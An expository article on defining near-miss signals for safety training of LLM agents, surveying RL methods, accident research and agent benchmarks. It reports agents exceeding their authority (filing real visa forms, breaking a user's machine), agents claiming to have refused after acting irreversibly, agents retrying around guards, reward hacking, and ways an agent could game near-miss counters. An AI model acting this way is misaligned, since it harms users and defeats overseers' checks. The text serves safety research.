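# Defining near-miss signals for training language model agents without inviting new gaming

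## Why near misses are wanted as a training signal

A language model agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools to run commands, edit files or query databases, reading each result before it takes the next step. Developers train agents largely by trial and error. They let the agent attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Serious harm is rare in these attempts, so the training has very few examples of what to avoid. Safety researchers in nuclear power and road transport faced a similar shortage of accidents and turned to near misses, events in which an accident could have followed but did not. Near misses could be used to train agents too, but once a near-miss count is part of the score, an agent can improve the count without becoming safer. This problem is worse for agents than in those older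 fields because training moves an agent's behaviour in whatever direction improves the score.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failed deployment, in which a new version of a web service did not start. While reading configuration files, the agent finds a production credential, a key that opens the live system and its customer data. The agent has no permission to use the key, and a stated rule forbids it to enter the live system without permission. If the agent logs in anyway, it commits a violation, an action that breaks a safety rule or causes the harm the rule exists to prevent.

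The run can also come close to that and end harmlessly. The agent may try the key and find that it has expired. A guard, a program that checks each tool call before it runs, may stop the login. A stop like this, from outside the agent, is called a block. The agent may also draft the login command, then drop it and ask the user what to do, which is called an abort. Each of these runs is a near miss. In all of them the agent turns towards the live system, and that turn is a precursor, an event that makes a later violation more likely.

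Something similar has already happened in practice. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August, and the department processed none of them. Other agents have caused damage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions one with remote access to a user's machine that changed the system until the computer no longer worked.

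### Reward, cost and the comparison of runs

In reinforcement learning, the policy gives the probability of each possible next action in the agent's current situation. When the agent is a language model, the model is the policy. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as one action that depends on all the tokens before it. For agents, treating a whole tool call as one action is often easier. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the request, the reasoning, the tool calls and their results. The reward is a number that measures how well the run did the task, such as 1 if the deployment works at the end and 0 if it does not.

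Training usually represents safety as a separate number, called the cost. A developer could assign a cost of 1 to every run that contains a violation, multiply it by a fixed weight, and subtract the product from the reward. *SafeDojo* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, objects to this fixed penalty because the result is sensitive to a hand-picked weight. A run with a high enough reward can also still score well after the penalty, even when its cost exceeds the limit the developer intended.

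Constrained training replaces the fixed penalty with a limit on expected cost. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives the standard form of the problem, which is to find the policy π with the highest expected reward J_R(π) among those whose expected cost J_C(π) is at most a budget d, for instance one violation per thousand runs. In practice the algorithm still multiplies the cost by a weight, but adjusts the weight during training. In SafeDojo the weight rises when the average cost exceeds d, so unsafe runs then count more heavily against the policy.

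Both schemes need some way to turn rewards and costs into changes in the model. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Earlier methods trained a second model to estimate how well a run ought to go, and compared the actual run with the estimate. As *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, GRPO drops the second model and compares runs with one another. The agent attempts the same prompt several times, often eight, and each attempt receives an advantage:

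advantage of a run = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes behaviour more likely if it came from runs with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage was negative. When all eight runs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group does not change the model. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, found that before training, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, got either none or all of its eight answers right on 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics training prompts. About half of the computation used on a random selection of those prompts would therefore produce no learning.

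### How little eight runs reveal about a rare violation

For safety violations, the loss is much greater than half. Koyluoglu gives the probability that a group of G runs has identical results as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance of success on one run. The same formula holds for violations if p is the chance of a violation. Suppose the coding agent commits one violation in 500 runs, so that p = 0.002, and the developer uses groups of eight. The chance that all eight runs commit a violation is negligible, and the chance that none does is 0.998⁸, or about 98.4%. Only about 1.6% of groups, or one in 63, contain a violation that can be compared with runs that had none.

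The remaining groups carry no information about safety, but they still change the policy. They differ in task reward, so the agent keeps learning from them to repair deployments by whatever means worked.

Averaging further weakens what the model learns from rare violations. *Selective Rollout* (2026), a study of GRPO for agents, points out that runs with zero advantage still count in the batch average, so they shrink the update in proportion to their share. In its training batches, about 40% of runs had zero advantage before its proposed fix and about 28% after. If a developer computes the cost advantage separately from the reward advantage, as SafeDojo does, 98.4% of runs in the example have zero cost advantage, and the safety part of the average update is about a sixtieth of what it would be on the informative groups alone. A larger weight on the cost would restore the size of the safety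 part but would increase the noise by the same factor.

The training signal from the one informative group is also imprecise. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives how each run's weight depends on the make-up of its group when there are only two possible scores. With one violation among eight runs, the offending run gets a weight of √7, about 2.6, against it, and each of the other seven gets about 0.38 in its favour. The weight applies to the whole run, so the sensible first half of the offending run, in which the agent read the logs and found the faulty setting, is penalised as much as the login. The other seven runs all get the same credit, whether the agent never looked at the key or tried it and found it expired.

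A budget on expected cost is also hard to enforce when violations are rare. In a training step with 32 prompts and eight runs each, a violation rate of one in 500 produces half a violation on average, and about 60% of such steps contain none. If the budget is one in 1,000, an algorithm that uses data only from the current step will usually measure the agent as within budget, although the true rate is double the limit. Averaging over many steps gives a better estimate but takes longer, and the policy changes in the meantime.

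A developer could get more signal from the violations themselves by enlarging the groups, but at this rate it takes about 350 runs per prompt before half the groups contain a violation. Choosing better prompts takes less computation. Koyluoglu's method predicts which prompts will produce mixed results before any computation is used on them, and it removed between 55% and 96% of the uninformative groups in mathematics training. Applied to safety, this would mean training heavily on situations where the agent often goes wrong, such as repositories that contain stray credentials. That seems sensible for hazards that somebody has already thought of. It offers less for other hazards because selection can only move effort to prompts where runs differ, as Koyluoglu notes of prompts the model never solves. The shortage also gets worse as the agent improves. An agent that commits one violation in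 5,000 runs produces an informative group only about once in 630.

Near misses are attractive as a training signal because they should be more common than actual incidents and because they happen at an identifiable step. A penalty applied when the agent tries the key would be a denser signal than an outcome score, giving feedback at more points in a run instead of once at the end.

### What accident research has made of near misses

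The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most exact definition of a precursor, based on how likely an accident was once the event had occurred. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the NRC's precursor programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The programme's first major report, in 1982, reviewed events from 1969 to 1979. When something disturbs a plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged, given that disturbance and any equipment failures that came with it. If equipment was only out of order for a time, they calculate how much that raised the probability of core damage over the period.

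According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, faulty equipment counts as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. A precursor is "important" at one in 10,000 or above and "significant" at one in 1,000 or above. For disturbances, the NRC uses a somewhat higher threshold at many plants to exclude routine shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked. In one review of a decade of operation, the NRC counted 138 precursors, while a record of core damage accidents would have had no entries for the same period. The last significant precursor it had recorded was in 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant.

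This is close to ideal for a training penalty, since an event would count for exactly as much as it raised the chance of harm. But the NRC can calculate its probabilities only because it has a risk model of each plant, including its safety systems and how they fail. Nobody has a comparable model of what a coding agent will do after it opens a file with a key in it. Ezell and colleagues take a looser definition of an AI "hazard" from the OECD. It covers any event that could plausibly lead to an incident, without giving a figure for how plausible that must be.

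Road researchers had no such model either, and they tested the link with data. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, used recordings of ordinary driving from 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors. They defined a near-crash as any circumstance that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre, close to the limits of what the vehicle could do, to avoid a crash. Near-crashes were roughly 10 to 15 times as frequent as crashes. Each additional near-crash was associated with a 1.23-fold increase in a driver's crash frequency. Every contributing factor found in the crashes also appeared among the near-crashes.

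If the same ratio held for agents, a developer with one violation in 500 runs could expect one near miss in every 33 to 50 runs. Between 15% and 22% of groups of eight runs would then contain at least one near miss, while only 1.6% would contain a violation. The ratio for agents may be quite different, and it depends heavily on what the developer counts as a near miss, but a gain of roughly this size would make the idea worth the trouble.

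The driving study also gives reasons for caution. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic density, road shape and surface condition. When Guo and colleagues pooled the two kinds of event, their estimates became more precise but consistently understated how dangerous each risk factor was. Drivers also reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. Some of that gap follows from the definition, since an event in which nobody took evasive action could hardly qualify as a near-crash. Even so, a collection of near misses over-represents the cases in which somebody reacted. The equivalent for agents would be a collection with too many runs that the guard blocked or the agent abandoned, and too few that went straight through to the harm.

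*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) reached a narrower conclusion than earlier work. It rated 2,000 near-crashes from a larger driving study by severity and found them useful for modelling crashes of moderate and high severity, but called for further research on extreme crashes. This is a problem for using near misses to prevent catastrophic behaviour by agents, because extreme events are the main concern there.

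Guo and colleagues compared drivers with one another, and nobody was paying those drivers to lower their near-crash count. The result supports using near-crashes as evidence of who is at risk, but it does not establish that a driver who learns to have fewer near-crashes will have fewer crashes. Training on near misses depends on a very similar claim.

### Lucky runs and final scores

People are poor at learning from near misses even when they know the facts. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They defined near misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and quite differently after a failure. In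 further studies, people with information about a near miss chose a riskier option than people without it. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

Training that scores only the final outcome produces a similar error. Suppose that eight runs of the deployment task include no violation and that four of them get the service running. GRPO gives each of those four an advantage of +1. One of them found the fault in the build script without accessing the live system. Another tried the production key, found it had expired, and then fixed the build script. Because the advantage applies to the whole run, training also makes the agent more likely to try the key, including on later occasions when the key is still valid.

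The parallel is limited, because Dillon and Tinsley attribute the mistake to people's feeling of safety, and the same mistake can occur in training without any such feeling. But the remedy they suggest, holding the manager accountable for the near miss, has a direct counterpart in training, which is to penalize the precursor regardless of how the run ends.

### Proxies and gaming

When training penalizes an agent for logged events, the count of those events is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Here the designer wants an agent that does not misuse credentials. Gaming, or reward hacking, means improving the measured quantity without doing what it was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from reasonable rewards in environments where a bug or omission lets the agent bypass the task, and adds that the border between the two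 is fuzzy.

A classic case of the flawed reward comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their simulated agent had to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. A beginner is unlikely to reach the goal by chance. Safety training has the same sparsity problem, except that the rare event is a harm rather than a success. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore used shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to help an agent learn. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away from it, so it could collect reward on every lap of a circle. They report that it kept circling its starting point in loops 20 to 50 metres in radius, in a passage reproduced in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

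In an example from Klassen's lecture slides, an agent loses one point for every move, gains three extra for a move towards the goal, and gains 100 for reaching it. A step forward followed by a step back earns a net one point, and the agent can repeat the pair indefinitely. If later rewards are not discounted, going back and forth eventually scores more than reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced known bugs of this kind to the form of the added reward and described a form, potential-based shaping, that avoids them.

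Randløv and Alstrøm could see their agent riding in circles, but similar gaming may be harder to spot in a coding agent, because the behaviour that lowers a near-miss count can look exactly like caution. If training penalises the deployment agent for every attempt to use the production key, the agent may learn to leave keys alone, or it may learn to reach the live system by a route the counter does not cover. A count of skipped safety checks has the same weakness, because it falls just as far when the agent runs every check and ignores the results as when it acts on them.

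## Events in an agent's run that could count as near misses

To count or penalise near misses, a developer needs a rule that a program can apply to the record of a run. Five events are obvious candidates: a required check that the agent skipped without bad consequences, a blocked call, an abort, hesitation in the reasoning, and proximity to a forbidden resource. Who controls an event matters as much as how to log it, because training can most easily change the events that the agent controls. The table applies the five candidates to the agent that has to repair a failed deployment. It assumes one extra rule, that before starting a deployment the agent must look up which system it will reach.

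| Event | What a program logs | Who controls it | In the deployment run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skipped check, lucky outcome | A state-changing call with no earlier read of a fact the rule depends on | The agent controls the skip, the environment controls the outcome | The agent redeploys without looking up the target, which happens to be the test system |
| Blocked call | The denied call, its arguments and the rule behind the denial | The agent proposes, the guard denies | The guard stops the login to the live system |
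| Abort | A planned action on a named resource, a stop, and no later call to that resource | The agent | The agent drafts the login, drops it and asks the user |
| Hesitation | Words of doubt in the reasoning just before a sensitive call | The agent, through its wording | The reasoning before the login includes "wait, this is the production key" |
| Proximity | The number of barriers left between the agent and the resource | The environment sets the barriers, the agent's steps can remove them | The agent reads the key, which was the last technical barrier |

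### Required checks that the agent skipped

The skipped check has the most exact definition of the five. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, a paper from IBM Research, built it on ToolGuard, an earlier system that uses language models to turn a company's written policy into short Python functions. Each function guards one tool that changes the system's state. In normal use it runs just before the tool call and blocks the call if it would break the policy. For the near-miss metric, the researchers run the same functions after the conversation is over, to find out which facts the decision should have rested on. The procedure has four steps:

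1. Find a call in the finished run that changes the system's state, and note its arguments.
2. Run the guard code for that tool with the same arguments.
3. Whenever the guard code fetches a fact, search the earlier part of the run for the same fetch, or for another one that returns the same fact.
4. If the search finds nothing and the run still ended in the correct state, record a near miss.

More formally, let R(c) be the set of reads that the guard code makes for a call c, and let E(r) be the set of reads that would supply the same fact as r. The agent was adequately informed if, for every r in R(c), some member of E(r) appears in the run before c.

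The paper's main example is a flight cancellation. The airline allows customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking, among other grounds. A customer gives a reservation number, says they booked this morning, and asks to cancel. A careful agent calls `get_reservation_details`, sees the booking time and cancels. A careless one cancels without checking. If the customer told the truth, both runs leave the same database behind, so a benchmark that compares the final database with the expected one passes both. The two runs differ in the replay, where the guard function, `within_24_hours`, calls `get_reservation_details` to get the booking time and compares it with the current time. That call is in the careful agent's history but not in the careless agent's. A call that listed all the customer's reservations in full would also count as a source, since it returns the booking time, but the customer's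 own statement does not.

If the customer had got the date wrong, the careless run would have ended in the wrong state and would count as a violation. Whether a skipped check counts as a near miss or a violation therefore depends on whether the customer is right. Suppose an agent skips the date check in 20 of 100 cancellations. If all 20 customers give the right date, the log shows 20 near misses and no violations. If two of them are wrong, it shows 18 near misses and two violations, so the near-miss count falls even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

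Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark with a written policy, a database and a simulated customer. They used a version in which other researchers had corrected errors. Each model attempted each of the 50 tasks four times, for 200 runs per model.

The result depends heavily on the search in step 3, which the researchers tried in two ways. One has a language model look for the fact in the earlier tool calls. The other has a language model write search code in advance, which people can inspect and fix. To score both methods, one researcher labelled about 400 runs by hand, half from Claude Sonnet 4 and half from Kimi-K2.5, and found near misses in 7% of each half. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found all of them with no false alarms. Search code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found all of them, but it often missed a read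 that was there, so only 41% of its alarms on the Claude runs and 35% on the Kimi runs were correct.

Direct search by a language model fell in between. With GPT-5.1-Codex, every alarm was correct, but the search found only 71% of the near misses in the Claude runs, compared with all of them in the Kimi runs. With Claude Sonnet 4, the search found 78% of the near misses in the Claude runs, and 78% of its alarms were correct. In the Kimi runs, it found all the near misses, and 74% of its alarms were correct.

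Seven per cent of 200 runs is 14, so the perfect score is based on about 28 cases across the two models, and the researchers chose the winning method on those same runs. The score is still good evidence that a program can detect skipped checks on this benchmark. But the weaker search code would have given a near-miss rate of 17% for Claude and 20% for Kimi instead of 7%, so changing the model that writes the code can more than double the count.

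With the better code, near misses appeared in 8% to 17% of the runs that changed the system's state:

| Model | Near misses, as a share of runs with a state-changing call | Policy violations, as a share of all runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-chat | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1% | 22.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 8.4% | 20.7% |

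Rabinovich and colleagues advise caution about the Qwen figure because that model changed the database in 144 of its 200 runs, often when it should not have, which makes its denominator unusually large. They found no clear relationship between the two columns, and GPT-5-chat has both the most near misses and the fewest violations. This is some evidence against treating skipped checks as precursors, since precursors ought to make violations more likely. But six models are too few to settle the question, and a skipped check can only lead to a violation on tasks where the unread fact would have changed the decision.

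Agents most often skipped the check that a new flight was still available before moving a passenger to it. The researchers added the tool for that check, `get_flight_status`, and one other tool because the benchmark lacked them, so some of the measured rate may come from a tool that agents didn't have in earlier uses of the benchmark. Agents also relied on the payment method in the original reservation, which might no longer be valid, without checking which methods the customer had on file.

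The program is most likely to count a harmless event as a near miss when the agent obtains a fact by a route the program does not recognise. In the deployment run, the agent might have learned the target system from a line in the build log instead of from the settings file. *trajectory-judge* (2026) reports a similar problem with a rule that required tools to be used in a fixed order. The rule caught all 50 runs in which the researchers had planted a wrong tool call, with no false alarms on clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by real agents that the benchmark's own checker had passed.

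The choice of required checks affects the rate even more. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses "corrupt success" to mean a correct final state that an agent reaches by breaking mandatory rules, which is a wider category than a missing read. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for procedural violations of any kind in 58 perfect-scoring τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found at least one in 48 of them (83%). One of the violations it counts is combining text for the user with a tool call in the same message, which breaks the benchmark's protocol but is hardly a near miss.

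A very loose rule has the opposite problem and flags too little. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents act only on proper authority, agents read something before acting in more than 99% of 6,246 runs. A program that checked only for a read would have flagged almost no runs, yet agents committed to an action prematurely in 32.8% of runs. Two of the tested configurations, Astra and Sol, did so in only 7.2% and 9.7% of runs, and both usually looked up the policy before they acted.

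### Skipped checks when a guard is present

Kang, Yu and Hwang (*POLICYGUIDE*, 2026) applied the IBM definition to single calls. They measured how many of the state-changing calls that GPT 5.4 executed in successful runs lacked at least one read that the ToolGuard code requires. On airline tasks, 25.4% of a plain agent's calls were near misses. The figure was 32.5% with PolicyGuard, which checks each state-changing call just before it runs, and 15.6% with PolicyGuide, which steps in earlier. After each message from the customer, PolicyGuide works out where the request stands in a flow chart of the policy and tells the agent what to do next, so the agent has usually made the required reads by the time it proposes a change. These figures are shares of calls, so they cannot be compared directly with the IBM figures, which are shares of runs.

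The higher rate of skipped checks with a guard on airline tasks is surprising, but it may be noise. The paper's success rates suggest that the comparison included about 45 runs by the plain agent and 46 with PolicyGuard. If those runs averaged about 1.4 state-changing calls each, as the retail runs did, the gap of seven percentage points is about five calls. On retail tasks, the guard made almost no difference (47.6% without it and 47.3% with it), while PolicyGuide again had the lowest rate, at 34.7%. All three set-ups scored zero on telecom tasks, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the measure's inability to represent what customers say or do on their own phones.

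In an earlier audit by the same three researchers, PolicyGuard had the opposite effect, lowering GPT 5.4's near-miss rate on the airline tasks from 33.8% to 29.1% (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026, *PolicyGuard*). The success rates in the two papers match trial by trial, which suggests that both audits used the same runs. If so, the opposite results must come from different ways of counting near misses. The later audit uses only calls from successful runs and derives the required reads from ToolGuard's code, while the earlier one describes its measure as a share of executed calls, judged against "ground-truth" prerequisites.

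The evidence against ToolGuard is more consistent. In the earlier audit, it raised the near-miss rate for all three agents, from 33.8% to 38.5% for GPT 5.4, from 14.7% to 35.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 18.5% to 22.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kang and colleagues suggest that agents respond to ToolGuard's fixed error message by changing the arguments and retrying until a call gets through, without ever making the missing read. They did not test this explanation directly.

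On tasks that require a change, ToolGuard makes seven to ten reads of its own per run, and these do not appear in the agent's history. A call that got past the guard may therefore rest on facts the guard had just looked up, even though the metric records a skipped check. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes the same kind of gate, which inspects the database before each write and raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. It is probably much less dangerous for the agent to skip a read when such a gate is in place, so a near-miss count that ignores the gate would probably overstate the risk.

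PolicyGuard makes no hidden reads, so its 32.5% would need another explanation. Its messages name a missing requirement, and an agent may supply that one item and leave the others undone. Reliance on the guard is a less likely cause, because these agents weren't trained with a guard. An agent trained with one could learn to leave the checking to it.

### Blocked calls

A blocked action is the easiest event to log, because the guard already has to decide whether to allow it. *AgentBouncer* (2026), for example, describes a guard for coding agents that checks individual file accesses and network requests within tool calls. It collects the requests it denies while a tool runs, and the agent receives a note about them with the tool's output. At this level, the agent may not have chosen the denied action. A build tool that checks for updates over the network could trigger a denial during an ordinary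 build.

Two developers can still count blocks differently, because guards record them differently. ToolGuard leaves each block in the trajectory as an error message, whereas PolicyGuard removes the blocked call and logs it separately. A program that reads only the trajectory would find all of ToolGuard's blocks and none of PolicyGuard's. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) computes its unsafe-action rate from executed actions only, so a run in which a guard stopped the agent just before an unsafe action counts as safe.

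The number of blocked calls also depends as much on the guard as on the agent. *TACT-Bench* (2026) ran two guards on 1,242 harmless conversations each. One guard blocked calls in 2.6% of the conversations, and all of those calls were unauthorised. The other blocked calls in 24.7%. Of the 374 calls it blocked, 175 were authorised but held until the agent had completed a step such as asking for confirmation, and another 147 were authorised but never let through. So 86% of the events that a simple counter would log as near misses under the second guard were authorised calls.

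People who use coding agents also see authorised actions blocked. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incident reports, includes a case in which a user had authorised the deletion of certain cache folders and the exact commands had been checked beforehand. The system still rejected them, and the only explanation it gave was "blocked by policy". In the deployment run, a guard might likewise stop the agent from clearing an old build folder because the path contains the word "production".

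Retries inflate the count further. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under a strict security policy and recorded at least one blocked action in 675 of 2,051 runs. Network denials made up 90.5% of all blocked actions, mostly because agents kept trying. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 such denials, while runs that hit a privilege restriction averaged 1.4. Five tasks accounted for half of the total. Counting each forbidden resource once per run, and recording retries separately as a sign of persistence, would make more sense.

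### Aborts and hesitation

An abort is harder to detect than a block because nothing has to happen outside the agent. The simplest solution is to give the agent a formal way to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds a tool that lets a coding agent hand a problem to a person. The agent fills in fields for the restriction it met, the errors it saw, the recovery steps it tried and the outside action that would let the work continue. A program can compare these entries with the recorded tool calls without needing a language model to interpret the run. In the deployment example, an abort would then be a hand-over that names the live system, with no later call that reaches it.

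The last condition is essential. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A program that looked only for refusal wording would record these violations as aborts, so the benchmark also checks the tool calls.

Harmless stops are common wherever stopping is easy. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) includes one instruction that lets the agent quit whenever it wants and a stricter one that lists reasons for quitting, such as being unable to rule out negative consequences for any possible next action. Under the looser instruction, an agent that gives up on the deployment because it cannot find the build log looks the same as one that gives up because it could only continue by using the production key. Requiring a reason would help to separate the two cases, but the agent writes the reason, and once stops affect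 the score, it has an incentive to give whichever reason scores best.

Hesitation appears only in the agent's own text, so a basic detector is a list of phrases. *TrigReason* (2026) derives its list from 960 reasoning traces from two small models working on competition mathematics. A larger model picked out passages where the reasoning stalled, and the researchers collected frequent word patterns, kept those that reliably expressed doubt, and matched them automatically in new text. A near-miss detector could apply such a list to the reasoning just before a call to a sensitive resource.

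The same word can mean different things in different models. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found "wait" in over 95% of reasoning traces from Qwen models, 17.6% from Mistral 4 Small and 2.7% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) therefore builds a separate word list for each model. That may be enough to monitor a fixed model, but training changes the model. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) found that what "wait" indicates shifts with the training recipe and even between checkpoints, the saved versions of one model.

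A word of doubt also doesn't show that the model is still undecided. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of "wait" before the probability of the answer jumps from uses after the jump, when the model has its solution and is double-checking. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found "wait" and "but" among the most frequent markers at the start of sentences both before and after a model settles on its answer. So if an agent has already decided to leave the production key alone and writes "wait, let me double-check the port number", the detector would wrongly count a near miss. This is the weakest candidate of the five events, at least when the detector works from words alone.

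### Distance from a forbidden resource

The obvious measure of proximity for a coding agent, the number of steps between two places in the file system, can misrepresent how close the agent is to gaining access to the live system. Suppose the production key is in `deploy/config/live.key` and a repair requires the agent to read `deploy/config/service.yaml`. The agent scores as very close to the key because the files are in the same folder, although it has only done its job. If somebody once pasted the same key into an old log in a distant folder, an agent that reads the log scores as far from the protected file, even though it can now use the key to enter the live system.

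Counting the permissions still missing avoids both errors. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) represents permissions as a graph, in which a link from a user or agent to a resource means that the user or agent may access it. The distance could then be the smallest number of links someone would have to add for the agent to reach the resource. If the live system requires a network connection and a valid key, and the build machine already has the connection, the agent starts at a distance of one. The distance stays at one when the agent reads `service.yaml` and falls to zero when it reads the key, wherever it finds the key.

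The stray key is also difficult to account for, because it lets the agent log in without being authorized to. A graph of official permissions would not change when the agent reads the key. The program therefore has to count what the agent is technically able to do, which requires information such as whether the key has expired.

A second source of error is legitimate access. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) compares agents that can see every dangerous tool throughout a task with agents that receive such a tool only at the final, authorised step. With all tools available, the distance is zero from the start, so it gives a monitor no information. With restricted tools, the distance drops to zero exactly when the system has approved the action, so a monitor using it would flag a permitted email as the closest approach to danger. A usable signal would have to ignore barriers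 that somebody removed on purpose and record only the others, such as the one that falls when the agent opens a file containing a key.

An agent can be close to a resource without moving to misuse it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that keep a memory across tasks, draws this distinction by dividing a failure into a precondition, a trigger and a violation. In one case, an office assistant in a medical practice has stored notes about patient A's diabetes treatment, which is the precondition. Patient B, also diabetic, asks about medication, and the question triggers retrieval of the notes. The violation occurs when the assistant puts A's details into its reply to B. In the deployment example, the key within reach is the precondition, the failed deployment is the trigger because it gives the agent a use for the key, and the login is the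 violation. Proximity signals record the precondition, while blocks, aborts and any hesitation about the key come after the trigger.

In their framework, every violation caused by memory requires the precondition, so a monitor that watches for preconditions can catch nearly all such violations. Their monitor checked the incoming message and the retrieved notes before the agent had written anything. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical scenario and 98.4% in one set in a university registrar's office. But its F1, a combined score for precision and recall, was only 0.69 and 0.57. These figures imply that roughly half of the alarms in the medical scenario and 60% in the registrar's office were false. An agent often has dangerous material at hand and does nothing wrong with it. Penalizing the precondition would therefore punish many harmless runs, unless a learned risk score could pick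 out the runs likely to end in a violation.

The same study gives a reason not to rely on aborts and hesitation alone. It tested tool-using agents on 20 routine developer tasks in which the agent followed its own earlier notes and could expose a credential. Violations became more frequent as harmless material accumulated in memory in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the unsafe behaviour.

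### Violations that no visible event precedes

All five definitions assume that something in the run distinguishes a dangerous action from a safe one, which is not always true. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an assistant whose user asks it to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The assistant shares all three files in the folder: a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The sheet is a headcount-planning document that the personnel department had put there temporarily, and only that department and managers may see it. Neither the sheet's name nor anything else the agent can see indicates this.

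None of the five events occurs here. The agent has permission to open and share the files, so no barrier remains for a proximity measure to count. The agent has no reason to hesitate or stop, and a guard with only the agent's information has no grounds to block it. The IBM metric finds no skipped check, because no tool would have returned the missing fact. Rabinovich and colleagues explicitly assume that a tool exists for every necessary fact, and they added the two missing tools to make this true.

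Wu and Gong built 60 risky cases of this kind, along with 60 safe ones, and ran five models on them. The models committed the violation in 90% to 98% of the risky cases. The instructions probably raised the rate, since they told the agent to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions. When the researchers added the general policy rules to the instructions, but not the facts about particular files and people, violations fell from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases. So an agent that knows such rules exist can become more careful without knowing which file they apply to. With the rules added, the violation rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

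A checker outside the agent can do better if it has the hidden facts. The researchers gave their checker a complete record of who may see which document, and it blocked 267 of 304 violations, with five false alarms. A filter that could inspect only visible content caught about 40%. The checker had favourable conditions, because its rules covered the benchmark's own categories of violation and few organisations have such a complete record.

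With that record, some of these violations have a precursor. In one case, the agent reads a document meant for partners, then a confidential financial report, and then emails a summary of both to an outside contact. The checker records that the source is confidential when the agent opens the report, one step before the email. To the agent, and to any monitor limited to the agent's view, opening the report looks like any other read.

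## The case for penalising near misses directly

The simplest way to use a near miss is to penalise the agent for it. Developers who favour this consider coming close to harm bad in itself, however the run ends. An agent that tries an expired production key should still be penalised for the attempt. With enough penalties, it should learn to stay further from harm, much as a driver fined for tailgating may leave a longer gap without ever having hit anyone.

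Nearly all the evidence comes from robots and simulated control tasks, where a program can read distances and speeds directly and a simulated machine can crash thousands of times without real damage. The distinction between the action an agent proposes and the action that takes effect carries over most easily to tool calls. In control, a safety filter checks the proposed action against a model of the machine and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, applies the same distinction to language models. The model proposes a tool call, and a policy, sandbox, filter or person determines whether a high-risk call goes ahead.

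Other guards besides ToolGuard and PolicyGuard already work this way. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks every proposed call against a policy written in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. On τ²-bench, unguarded agents built on five Qwen models executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and guarded agents executed none. *ToolSafe* (2026) uses a trained model as the guard and gives the agent feedback instead of ending the task. Both systems use denials to correct the agent during the run, but a developer could also log each denial and penalise the agent for it in training.

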